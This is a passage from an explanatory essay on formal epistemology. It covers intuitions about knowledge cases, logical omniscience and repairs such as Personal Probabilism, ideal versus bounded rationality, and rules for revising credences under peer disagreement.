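Some verdicts also depend on what people have just read. Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg tested this in 2008 with a character called Truetemp, whose brain has been altered so that his beliefs about the temperature are always right, though he doesn't know why. Students were more willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who made a lucky guess, and less willing if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge. In 2010, Jennifer Wright found similar shifts for Truetemp and for the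 fake barns, but not for clearer cases. Her participants were less confident about the cases on which their verdicts shifted. This suggests that philosophers should put less weight on verdicts that feel uncertain, rather than stop using cases altogether.

David Colaço, Wesley Buckwalter, Stich and Machery reported in 2014 that people mostly said the driver in the fake barn case *does* know he is looking at a barn, although they were less inclined to say so than in ordinary cases of knowledge. Cohen and Comesaña are also not convinced that the driver lacks knowledge, and count it in their model's favour that it produces no cases of this type. The thermometer at 21 degrees is such a case, since the woman has no false belief about the temperature. Williamson replied that the cases in his model differ from the original fake barns in important ways, and that a lack of conviction among some epistemologists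 is not an argument. But the experiments give some reason to be less sure of his new cases than of Gettier's.

The model's calculation does not rely on verdicts about cases, but the choice of rule does, which makes the model a weaker check on the stories. Philosophers defend their rules by asking whether a man outdoors knows that it is at least 65 degrees, or whether someone can know that a tree is not a millimetre taller than it is. Experimenters could also test these verdicts, which are probably no firmer than the verdict about Smith. Models and stories may still support each other, because they are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. In a 2015 follow-up, Williamson recommends looking for agreement between them and extends his argument to looser notions of justification on which conjunction closure fails.

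He also gives a reason to doubt that any list of conditions will define knowledge, whatever method philosophers use to find the list. Suppose knowledge depends on two qualities, each scored from 0 to 10, and a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Beliefs that score 9 and 4 or 4 and 9 might then be knowledge, while one that scores 4 and 4 is not. A definition that sets a separate minimum for each quality cannot give this result. If the first two beliefs pass, neither minimum is above 4, so the third passes as well.

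## The thinker who knows all of logic

In Hintikka's logic of knowledge, a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. Probabilism makes a similar demand on credences. The axioms of probability require her to have credence 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to recognise, and to be at least as confident of a conclusion as of any premise that entails it, however long the proof. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

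The requirement is harmless in simple cases. Bayesians first applied their theory to questions such as whether a coin is biased, where, as Pettigrew (2020) points out in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, the logical relations between the possible answers and the possible evidence are easy to see. In mathematics they are often hard to see. Lagrange's four-square theorem states that every positive whole number is the sum of four squares, counting 0 as a square, as in 310 = 17² + 4² + 2² + 1². Suppose a careful amateur has tested the theorem on a few hundred numbers and is 95 per cent confident of it. The theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so if she is certain of those, her credence of 0.95 violates probabilism.

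Someone who has never looked up the millionth decimal digit of pi will probably give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. It follows from the definition of pi that the digit is 1, so probabilism requires her to be certain of it. Yet if she became certain without calculating anything, most people would think her reckless.

The arguments for probabilism imply that her credence is irrational. If she sells, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 1, she will lose 90 cents in every possible world, because pi has the same digits in all of them. For the same reason, a credence of 1 would be more accurate than hers in every possible world. But she cannot see this, and only a bookmaker who knew the digit could set out to exploit her.

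### Too many numbers

In his 1986 book *Change in View*, the American philosopher Gilbert Harman raised a different difficulty about how many credences a person would need, even if she were perfect at logic.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain and 0.5 that her bus will be late. To work out how learning that it is raining should affect her opinion about the bus, she also needs a credence in the combination of rain and a late bus, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Two logically independent propositions have four combinations of truth and falsehood, and n have 2^n. Assigning a credence to each combination takes about a billion numbers for thirty propositions and about 10^90 for three hundred, which is billions of times the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

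Bayesians can reply that most propositions have little to do with one another. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies. If each of 300 propositions depends directly on at most three others, 2,400 numbers are enough. This solves the storage problem when the dependencies are sparse, but calculation can still take too long. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that working out exact probabilities from such networks is NP-hard in general, so in practice every known method is far too slow on some of them.

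Another reply is that people approximate. Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, mentions sampling as one way for Bayesians to allow for human limits. A traveller who imagines ten ways her journey might go, and arrives late in three of them, can act on a credence of about 0.3 without storing a table of probabilities. But her credence would vary from one set of imagined journeys to the next, so she would only roughly obey the probability axioms.

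### Possibilities not yet ruled out

The best-known repair for logical omniscience comes from *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published in 1967 and reprinted as Hacking (2012). The paper starts from Leonard Savage's observation that, to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

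According to the betting argument, a person is irrational if she would lose money in every logically possible world. Hacking replaced these worlds with the ones that are possible *for her*, roughly those she does not know to be false. Pettigrew counts a world as personally possible if nothing she has done so far, such as looking, remembering or reasoning, has ruled it out. The woman who sells the bet on pi has not ruled out any of the ten digits. She keeps her 10 cents in nine of the ten cases, so she faces no sure loss from her own point of view. The accuracy argument changes in the same way.

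The resulting norm, which Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism, becomes stricter as a person reasons. Suppose a student has credences in three formulas but has not yet thought about what they mean. The third is "if A is false, then B is true", which is equivalent to "A or B" in classical logic.

- At first, all eight combinations of truth and falsehood are open to her, so any credences are permissible, even 0.9 in A and 0.2 in the third formula.
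- Once she sees the equivalence, only four combinations remain. Her credence in the third formula must now be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum.
- If she then works out that A and B cannot both be true, her credence in the third formula must equal the sum, as the ordinary axiom requires.

Pettigrew also explains how to revise credences after learning something by logic alone. His example is a student who has just learned to use truth tables and is checking Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then". The table has four rows, one for each way p and q can be true or false, and the law is a logical truth if it comes out true in every row. Suppose she starts by giving each row a 90 per cent chance of coming out true, independently of the others. Each time she completes a row and finds that the law is true there, she rules out the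 possibilities in which it is false in that row, and conditionalizes as she would on any other evidence.

| Rows completed, all true | Credence in Peirce's law |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 |

Under ordinary probabilism, she would have been irrational until she had filled in the last row. On Pettigrew's account she is rational throughout.

Sometimes a person learns something on which she had no earlier opinion. When the first student realised what her third formula meant, she ruled out some combinations without becoming certain of any sentence she had been considering. Pettigrew's rule for such cases is to find weights for the open possibilities that reproduce her existing credences, delete the possibilities she has ruled out, and rescale the remaining weights. If she doesn't plan to revise her credences this way, someone could design bets before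 and after the discovery that would together lose her money in every personally possible world.

The rule can leave a lot open. Suppose a person's only credences are 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B. These fit the hypothesis that A and B always go together just as well as the hypothesis that the two are unrelated. If she learns that A and B are not both true, the rule permits her credence in A to fall to 0, as it should on the first hypothesis, or only to 1/3, as it should on the second.

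### An excuse for not thinking?

The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that Hacking's standard is too lax. He argued that it counts a person as rational as long as she is unaware of any incoherence in her credences, so someone who never reasons at all would be beyond criticism.

Hacking and Pettigrew answer with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose a person can get some information before making a decision, without giving anything up for it. By her current credences, she should expect to do at least as well if she gets the information first, and better if it might change her choice. Pettigrew applies this to thinking: if the expected gain from working something out outweighs the effort, she ought to do it, and we can criticise her if she doesn't.

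Suppose someone wins a prize if she correctly names the millionth digit of pi. If she guesses, she has one chance in ten of being right. If the prize is $100, knowing the digit is worth $90 more to her than guessing, so she should spend an hour computing it if she values the hour at less than $90. If the prize is $1, knowing the digit is worth only 90 cents more, and she should probably guess.

This explains why it seems irrational to doubt that A is false when one knows that neither A nor B is true, since the reasoning takes almost no effort. It also explains why a logic teacher has less excuse than a first-year student for doubting the same formula. A being that could think instantly and without effort would have to know all of logic, but it could still not know the weather in Paris, because learning that requires observation.

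A weakness of this answer is that working out whether a piece of reasoning is worth the effort also takes effort. If a person must always weigh that effort too, she can never begin, and if she may stop weighing, the theorem does not specify when. Savage suspected that any theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

### Learning that a theory entails a fact

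In 1983, Daniel Garber wanted to explain how scientists can learn from a proof. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounts for the difference. This seemed excellent evidence for the theory, but conditionalization cannot explain why. Everyone was already certain of the shift, and conditionalizing on something certain changes nothing. Learning that the theory entails the shift doesn't help either, because a probabilistically coherent scientist would already have known that it does.

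Garber's solution was to treat "the theory entails the shift" as a separate sentence that a scientist may be unsure of, like any empirical claim. Suppose she has the following credences.

| | Theory entails the shift | Theory does not entail it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory is true | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Theory is false | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.20. When she finds the proof, she rules out the possibilities in the right-hand column, and her credence rises to 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. With different starting credences, her credence in the theory could have fallen, so defenders of Garber's approach have to explain why a proof of this kind should normally count in a theory's favour.

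The approach also keeps much of the idealization. Garber's scientist may doubt whether one sentence entails another, but she must still be certain of every truth of elementary logic that she can state in her limited vocabulary. Even with only p and q, some of these truths are as long as a book. Skipper and Bjerring argue in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that people would fail to recognise logical truths whatever their vocabulary, mainly because they have limited time and ability to reason.

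### Reasoning in steps

Skipper and Bjerring agree with Hacking that people may leave logically impossible situations open, but they want a model of someone who is nevertheless competent at logic. They show that requiring her to recognise only the obvious consequences of what she accepts would still make her certain of Lagrange's theorem. A proof of the theorem is a long chain of obvious steps, so any possibility that includes the axioms of arithmetic but not the theorem must include the premises of some obvious step but not its conclusion. If we exclude every possibility that breaks an obvious step, we exclude all such possibilities, and she is once again certain of the theorem.

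Their solution is to represent competence by what a person can do next, rather than by the credences she already has. They describe her by a list of inference rules and a number n, the number of reasoning steps she can take. Someone with n = 0 cannot draw any conclusions, while a logically omniscient thinker can take any number of steps.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it is raining but has not considered whether it is raining or snowing. The model does not require her to have any confidence that it is raining or snowing. But she can add that claim to every open possibility that includes rain by a single step of reasoning, and her credence in it will then be at least 0.7. Skipper and Bjerring prove more generally that if a conclusion follows from a premise in at most n steps, a person who can take n steps can become at least as confident of the conclusion as she is of the premise.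 If her credence in the premise is low, reasoning alone will not make her certain of the conclusion.

In this model, an open possibility may include A and include B without including "A and B", so the usual definition of conditional probability no longer makes sense. Skipper and Bjerring replace it with one based on the possibilities that include both A and B, whether or not they include "A and B", and recover Bayes' theorem. Francesco Berto and Mark Jago objected that the model describes what a person can infer but not what she *should* infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that it would be a mistake to require every inference a person can make. From the fact that it is raining, she could infer that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on, filling her mind with useless conclusions. Pettigrew considers their project complementary to his own, since theirs represents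 the reasoning itself and his concerns how to revise credences once the reasoning has succeeded.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues took another approach in 2016, called logical induction. It is a computable method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and keeps revising them, so that no efficiently computable betting strategy with limited losses can make unlimited profits against it. It can learn to give each possible value of a digit far along in pi a probability of about 0.1 before computing that digit, but the algorithm they describe is much too slow for practical use.

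### What use is an ideal that nobody can meet?

One can keep probabilism as an ideal instead of weakening it. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends studying the norms for perfectly rational thinkers with unlimited computing power, and holds that these norms also apply to human beings, who fail to meet them.

Carr points out that the distinction between ideal and non-ideal epistemology differs from the one between formal and informal epistemology. Epistemology is non-ideal if its norms take account of human limitations, whether or not it uses mathematics. Skipper and Bjerring's model is formal and non-ideal, while Carr describes much of her own work as informal and ideal. Pasnau's *Epistemology Idealized* also describes ideals informally, arguing that for most of history philosophers were less interested in defining knowledge than in the best cognitive state humans could hope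 to reach. So a philosopher who objects to logical omniscience is objecting to one kind of norm, and has not yet given a reason to reject mathematical methods.

Carr uses an analogy to explain how an unreachable norm can apply to people. A woman's library books are due at 6 p.m., and at 5:40 she is an hour away. She ought to return the books by 6, but given where she is, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true because "ought" picks out the best of the options under consideration, and fewer options are under consideration in the second claim. Similarly, a person ought never to lose any evidence, but if she has forgotten some of it, her credences ought to fit the evidence she remembers. On this view, ideal and non-ideal epistemologists rank states of opinion on the same scale but hold different limitations fixed.

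Someone might ask why the ideal should include all of logic but not all other truths. Carr argues that a norm of believing every truth would defeat itself. If it is raining and a man is unsure whether it is, then under this norm he ought to believe both that it is raining and that he is unsure. But if he came to believe the first, the second would no longer be true.

She then argues that only the top of the scale is *normatively robust*, meaning that it doesn't depend on convention and that there is a privileged answer to which circumstances one should hold fixed. Her main example, developed from Sinan Dogramaci's work, is a man who infers Lagrange's theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The inference is valid, so it can never lead him from true axioms to a false conclusion. Yet most people would call his belief a lucky guess, although they accept a direct inference from "it is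 raining and cold" to "it is raining".

Carr's explanation is that people criticise one another's reasoning partly so that they can rely on one another's testimony. This works only if they share a manageable set of rules, and many different sets would do equally well. Our objection to the man's leap therefore reflects a convention. An ideal thinker can use every valid rule, so needs no convention to choose between them.

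The same goes for excuses. We do not blame people for having a limited memory, but we do blame them for overestimating how well they drive, though both failings are very common and can be reduced with effort. Carr doubts that any principled line separates the limitations that lower the standard from those that make people fall short of it. She does not dismiss non-ideal epistemology, but thinks it needs a theory of the ideal, along with psychology and a study of people's conventions.

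### Getting closer

If people cannot reach an ideal, they might still benefit from approaching it. Julia Staffel defends this idea most fully in her 2019 book *Unsettled Thoughts*. She measures how far a person's credences are from ideal ones and asks what the person gains by reducing the distance. If the woman whose credences in rain and in no rain were both 0.6 moves both to 0.55, she is still incoherent, but her sure loss falls from 20 cents to 10 and her squared error from 0.52 to 0.505. So the arguments for full coherence also give her a reason to become less incoherent.

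But some ways of getting closer to the ideal do harm. Suppose another woman has a credence of 0.8 in rain and 0.2 in no rain, while her evidence supports 0.6 and 0.4. She corrects the first credence to 0.6 and leaves the second as it was. Neither credence is further from the ideal, and one is closer. Judged by the evidence, her expected squared error has fallen from 0.56 to 0.52. But her credences, which used to be coherent, now add up to only 0.8, so someone could buy a $1 bet on each outcome from her for 80 cents in total, and she would lose 20 cents whether or not it rained.

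Economists study a general version of this problem in the theory of the second best. When one condition for the best outcome can't be met, satisfying the others may be a mistake. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (2026) applies the theory to Bayesian cases and to the division of labour between inquirers, and argues that "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous. Carr also denies that the second-best state must be the one closest to the best. The man who believes Lagrange's theorem without a proof has the same credence as an ideal thinker, but by ordinary standards he should give it up until he has one.

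### Rationality within limits

Thorstad begins with people's limits. Nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be unreasonable to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, because the walk would take time and energy from other things. He thinks the same is true of reasoning. His approach comes from Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality. It focuses on how people arrive at their beliefs rather than on the beliefs themselves.

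On this view, it is often rational to use a heuristic, a quick method that ignores some of the evidence. Heuristics save effort, and they are sometimes more accurate too, because a method that uses every detail of past cases may mistake accidents for patterns. Whether a heuristic is rational depends on where a person uses it. For example, estimating how long a train journey will take by adjusting the time of a similar one works well on a familiar network but badly in a country with much slower trains.

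A reasonable method can occasionally lead to incoherent credences. Thorstad would say that this incoherence, whether or not we call it irrational, came from rational inquiry, and that the person could have avoided it only by wasting effort. His book *Inquiry Under Bounds* develops this into a consequentialist theory, which judges inquiry by the value it promotes. Z Quanbeck, a contributor to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, objects that this standard is demanding. If a person must inquire in whatever way has the best consequences, many of the apparent biases that Thorstad hopes to vindicate may be irrational after all.

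Thorstad also replies to Carr, denying that a theory of limited thinkers has to be conventional. One could hold, for instance, without appealing to any convention, that each person should reason in whatever way makes her own beliefs most accurate, given her abilities. He proposes holding fixed the limitations of a person's cognitive architecture, the parts of her mental equipment that stay constant over time and across tasks. This includes the capacity of her working memory but not her inflated opinion of her driving, because she could reach a different opinion with the same equipment.

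This line sorts most of Carr's examples as people expect, but it is harder to apply to one from neurology. After a brain injury, some patients insist that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and no proof convinces them otherwise. Thorstad counts delusional reasoning as a poor strategy that a person's architecture does not force on them. But if the injury has permanently changed the architecture, his proposal seems to excuse the patient, whom most people would call irrational.

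Other critics object to a wider range of idealizations. McKenna and Dunne, in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, draw on the political philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that theories of a perfectly just society had distracted philosophers from actual injustice. They think epistemologists have similarly ignored psychology, differences in power, institutional failings and the amount of misleading information in circulation. A theory that leaves these out cannot explain their effects, and its advice may backfire. Believing what one reads unless there is a specific reason for doubt would serve readers well if publishers were honest, but it makes readers easy targets for propaganda when publishers are not.

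Mona Simion replies that epistemologists should study how people ought to form beliefs and leave it to psychologists and sociologists to find out how they do. She accepts that their findings limit what people ought to do, because nobody ought to do the impossible. This brings her fairly close to Thorstad, who wants to work out what people ought to do within their limits. Brett Karlan argues that even someone reasoning alone needs non-ideal epistemology, because a useful answer to "how should I reason?" must take into account how little time and memory she has.

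### Should a norm be something people can follow?

Smartt (2025), in *Formal epistemology without demandingness*, argues that formal epistemologists should not want excessively demanding norms. One purpose of the normative models they build is to guide people, and a norm that nobody can follow does not do this. He also argues that models in epistemology can succeed in guiding people, which many philosophers sceptical of formal work would deny.

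Bayesians have usually defended their norms another way, by saying that a person who falls short of logical omniscience violates a genuine norm but may be blameless. Smartt discusses this strategy in an earlier paper. It softens the criticism of the student who doubts Peirce's law, but it doesn't help her decide how confident to be. She can't apply the norm "Be certain of every logical truth" while she is still trying to find out whether Peirce's law is one. Conditionalization, by contrast, can guide the woman who tests positive for a rare illness, since she can do the calculation on paper. So formal norms may be usable for small, well-defined problems even if nobody could apply them to all their opinions at once.

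Hughes argues in *Epistemology Without Guidance* that whether a theory gives usable guidance is irrelevant to whether we should accept it, and he applies this to the use of idealization in Bayesian epistemology. If he is right, the student's predicament is not evidence against logical omniscience, though she would still need some other theory for guidance on what to do.

*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) responds to Carr's claim that only ideal norms are robust. It argues that anyone who wants robust norms must check whether the central results of ideal epistemology hold in other circumstances, and that capturing the fundamental nature of epistemic norms requires the kind of framework non-ideal epistemologists use. Carr could answer that her use of "robust" concerns convention and context, not whether a result survives a change of assumptions. But the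 case of the woman who corrected only one of her two credences shows why the check matters, because a thinker who could adjust all her credences at once would never have faced her problem.

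## Splitting a restaurant bill: disagreement between equals

People who are not logically omniscient can check their answers against other people's. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) asked how fallible people should react when the answers differ.

Five friends at a restaurant agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the total evenly. Everyone can see the bill. One woman works out in her head that each person owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have often done this before, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and neither feels surer than usual. Philosophers call two such people *epistemic peers*, meaning that they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen concludes that both should become less confident in their own answers and consider $43 and $45 about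 equally likely.

The disagreement is as much evidence that the woman who got $43 made a mistake as that her friend did. Before they began, she would have said that if their answers differed, they were equally likely to be wrong. She also knew then that her own reasoning would seem convincing to her, so finding it convincing gives her no new evidence about who is wrong. Christensen concludes that she should set aside the reasoning that led her to $43 when she considers who made the mistake, so she can't argue that her friend must be wrong because the answer is $43.

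The woman does not have to take every answer seriously. If her friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, she could have kept her confidence. Her friend would evidently have missed that a share cannot exceed the total. Checking for this is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, whoever does it, so she can rely on the check without assuming that her own sum is right.

### The equal weight view

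In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) introduced the name *equal weight view* for the idea that a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. His main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and compare their verdicts without ever learning the results. Suppose one of them may be 70 per cent confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70 and be almost certain that she is the better judge. That is absurd, because all she has learned is that they disagreed.

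The view seems to have the unwelcome consequence that most people should suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial, because they have thoughtful, well-informed friends who disagree with them about politics or religion. Elga replies that such friends are often not peers on the question at issue. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about whether human beings have souls and whether rights matter in ethics. Ann therefore does not expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion, even setting aside her own reasoning on that question. This reply may only move the problem to souls and rights, where Ann still needs some reason to trust her own judgement.

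### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly (2006) argued in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that once a person has thoroughly examined the evidence, a peer's disagreement does not by itself undermine her view. Christensen answered with the example of a larger dinner party, where 17 people who are brilliant at arithmetic all get $45 and the woman gets $43. It would be grossly irrational for her to remain as confident as before, even if $43 is correct.

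Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives a more moderate objection. Two people have the same evidence about a hypothesis. The evidence supports a credence of 0.2, but one of them has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If they split the difference, both move to 0.5. Kelly accepts that the person who judged the evidence correctly may have to become a little more confident in the hypothesis when she learns of the other's opinion, but he finds it implausible that she must move as far as the person who misjudged it. After they meet, they still have the original evidence, along with two new facts about how each of them judged it. If they simply split the difference, the original evidence no longer affects what they should believe.

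Kelly's other example is worse for the equal weight view. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They meet and split the difference at 0.8. Each was unreasonable before the meeting, and all they have learned is the other's mistaken opinion, yet on the equal weight view 0.8 is now the reasonable credence. Kelly's alternative, the *Total Evidence View*, is that a person's credence should depend on both the original evidence and the opinions.

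The restaurant case is awkward for Kelly, because the figures on the bill logically settle what each person owes. If the original evidence kept its full force, the woman who added correctly would not have to change her mind. He can say that it keeps only some of its force, but then he needs to explain how much. Neither woman can tell by introspection which of them added correctly, so his objection is stronger as a claim about what the evidence supports than as advice to them.

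### What does "equal weight" mean?

Kelly took the equal weight view to mean averaging the two credences, a natural reading since Christensen had recommended coming close to "splitting the difference" with a peer. But Elga had said that the view does not always require averaging, partly because two people may be peers on some questions and not on others.

Averaging conflicts with conditionalization. Suppose two doctors are wondering whether a patient has a disease (H) and whether her test will be positive (E).

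| | H and E | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Second doctor | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.70 |

If the test comes back positive before they talk, the first doctor's credence in the disease becomes 0.40/0.50, or 0.80, and the second's becomes 0.05/0.10, or 0.50. The average is 0.65. If they instead average their credences first and then learn the result, they arrive at 0.225/0.30, or 0.75. They have the same information in both cases, so the order should not matter.

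The results differ because the first doctor thought a positive test five times as likely as the second did. When they average all their credences equally before the result is in, her opinion of how likely the disease is given a positive result gets five times as much weight as her colleague's. Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, traced two problems for Elga's framework to a similar dependence on order.

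Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, tried to find an exact rule that Bayesians could accept. One of their examples shows that averaging can also reverse an opinion that both people share. Suppose two friends each think a restaurant is slightly less likely to be quiet if there is a football match that night. For one friend, a match lowers the probability of quiet from 0.40 to 0.33, and for the other, from 0.70 to 0.69. If they average their credences in all four combinations of match or no match and quiet or not quiet, a match instead raises the probability of quiet from 0.55 to 0.59. This happens because one friend thinks a match and a quiet restaurant are both likely, while the other thinks both are unlikely, so averaging makes the two positively correlated.

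Averaging can even violate the probability axioms. If the friends are peers about only two of the four combinations, and they average those and leave the rest alone, one friend's credences add up to 1.25 and the other's to 0.75. Jehle and Fitelson compared this rule with three repairs:

| Rule | Always obeys the axioms | Order never matters | Both end with the same credence | Both move equally far |
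|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, and change nothing else | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average, and adjust other credences as little as possible | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stay near the average and agree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stay near the average and make equal moves | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The rules that stay near the average work only if they are allowed to differ from it by more than 1/16 in the football example, and by more than 0.1 in some others. Even then, the friends cannot always reach agreement while making equal concessions, although "equal weight" seems to promise both. McCutcheon criticises Jehle and Fitelson's argument and points out that Bayesian updating approximates splitting the difference in some special scenarios.

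### Multiplying instead of averaging

A Bayesian can treat a friend's credence as a piece of evidence and conditionalize on it. Doing this exactly is hard, because she would need to have an opinion beforehand about how likely her friend was to report each possible credence. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a shortcut. They suppose that the probability of a friend's reporting credence q in a hypothesis is proportional to q if the hypothesis is true, and to 1 − q if it is false. A report of 0.8 is then four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. By Bayes' theorem, someone whose own credence was p should move to

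pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

The rule multiplies the two people's odds. A credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so if both have that credence, the new odds are 16 to 1, and both should move to 16/17, or about 0.94.

Averaging rules this out, because the average of two numbers never lies outside their range. Yet the higher credence is often right. Suppose two spectators have independently watched the end of a close race, and each is 80 per cent confident that Horse A won. When they compare notes, each should become more confident. Christensen later gave a similar example, in which a doctor is 97 per cent confident of a dosage and an equally qualified colleague has independently reached 96 per cent. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 96.5 per cent, even though her colleague agrees with her. The multiplicative rule would raise it to 99.9 per cent.

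Easwaran and colleagues count their rule as a version of the equal weight view because exchanging the two people's credences would not change the result. In the original restaurant case, it gives the same verdict as Christensen. Suppose each woman gives her own answer 0.90, the other's answer 0.02, and each of eight other amounts 0.01. After multiplying, $43 and $45 have a probability of about 0.49 each, compared with 0.46 after averaging, so the case gives no reason to prefer either rule. The rules differ more when the women agree. If both had got $43 with these levels of confidence, averaging would leave them at 0.90, while multiplying would take them above 0.99. The increase seems right, because two separate slips would rarely produce the same wrong answer.

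The rules also differ when one person is undecided. Kelly's example is an atheist with a credence of 0.1 that God exists and an agnostic with 0.5. Averaging moves both to 0.3, but under the multiplicative rule the agnostic adopts 0.1 and the atheist stays there. The multiplicative result makes sense if the agnostic has no evidence either way. It is less plausible if she has studied the same arguments as the atheist and found them evenly balanced, because that gives him some reason to think he has overrated the arguments for atheism.

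Another advantage of multiplying is that the order in which a person consults several peers does not matter. Suppose a woman with a credence of 0.3 meets one peer with 0.5 and another with 0.8. If she averages each time, she ends up at 0.60 in that order and 0.525 in the opposite order. If she multiplies, she gets 0.63 either way. She could avoid the problem by recording everyone's opinions and averaging them all afresh, but her revised credence also affects her other opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, prove that if she adjusts those by Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, the multiplicative rule is the only standard one for which the order of consultation makes no difference.

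### When multiplying counts the same evidence twice

Two people in Southern California are planning a day at the beach. Neither has seen a forecast, but both know that 80 per cent of days there are sunny, so each has a credence of 0.8 in sunshine. The simple multiplicative rule would raise both credences to 0.94, which is wrong because they would be counting the same fact about the climate twice.

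As a remedy, Easwaran and colleagues suggest dividing the product of the two people's odds by the odds that come from the shared information. Here that gives 4 × 4 / 4, or odds of 4 to 1, so both stay at 0.8. If each of them then found separate evidence and moved to 0.9, the combined odds would be 9 × 9 / 4, or a credence of about 0.95, compared with 0.99 without the correction. But the correction requires them to know how much of their confidence comes from evidence they share, which may be hard to work out.

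People can also share all their evidence and still judge it independently. Suppose two forecasters study the same data, and each is 75 per cent sure that the data support a 0.6 chance of rain and 25 per cent sure that they support 0.4. Each therefore has a credence of 0.55 in rain. When they find that they agree, they should become more confident about *what the data support*, and the multiplicative rule raises that confidence from 75 to 90 per cent. Their credence in rain then rises only to 0.58, and no amount of agreement could raise it above 0.6. In the restaurant, by contrast, the bill determines the share, so becoming more confident about what the bill supports is the same as becoming more confident about the share.

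A third rule suits shared evidence better than simple multiplication. Geometric pooling multiplies two people's odds and then takes the square root, so two people at 0.8 stay there. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, study rules for forming a single group opinion, and hold that the choice between geometric and multiplicative pooling depends on whether the members' opinions rest on shared or private information. Applied to the two doctors and to two people with credences of 0.8, the three rules give these results:

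| Rule | Doctors learn E, then combine | Doctors combine, then learn E | Two people at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Multiplying | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

### What the case and the formulas each supplied

Christensen's question would not have come up in probability theory alone, because someone who obeys its axioms never adds up a bill wrongly. The restaurant case supplied both the problem and a verdict that any rule has to respect. Mathematical work then showed that people who accepted the verdict, and the slogan drawn from it, could disagree about every case in which two peers are on the same side. Stories were still useful after that, because the sunny beach shows what is wrong with always multiplying, and the doctors who agree about a dosage show what is wrong with always averaging.

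*Updating on the evidence of others (2024)* explains why multiplying works when a person learns someone's opinion but not the reasons for it. For opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to her own. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024) surveys averaging, multiplicative rules, and pooling with imprecise probabilities, which do not require a single exact number. In informal epistemology, *More Hope for Conciliationism* separates disagreement from the wider question of *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence that one's own thinking may be faulty. A doctor has such evidence if she learns that she has taken a drug that distorts most people's judgement. The paper concludes that if higher-order evidence should affect a person's beliefs about the original question, then she should probably also move towards a peer who disagrees with her.

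Choosing a different formula does not answer Kelly's objection. Averaging and multiplying both start from people's credences, whether or not the evidence supports those credences. Multiplying makes his second example worse, because the two people who misread their evidence as supporting 0.7 and 0.9 would move to 0.95 instead of 0.8. The correction for shared evidence would help only if they knew what that evidence supported, which they misjudged.

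## Why many epistemologists distrust the models, and the replies

The rules for averaging and multiplying opinions assume that people have credences to combine, and some philosophers doubt that anyone does. Others accept credences but complain that formal epistemologists change the subject, claim false precision, or write in symbols their colleagues cannot read.

### Are there any credences?

In 2017 the American philosopher Terence Horgan compared Bayesian epistemology to alchemy and to the theory of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought escaped from burning things. He wrote that, like these, it is "not about any real phenomena". Hájek and Lin suggest the reply that if phlogiston theory had been half as successful as Bayesianism, philosophers would still be teaching courses about it. But this shows only that Bayesianism is useful, and a theory can be useful without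 describing anything real. Statisticians, for example, can do useful work with an average family of 1.7 children, although no such family exists.

John Pollock, who thought the lottery and preface paradoxes needed different treatment, was also sceptical about credences. He held that people reason mostly with full beliefs, supported by reasons that later information can defeat.

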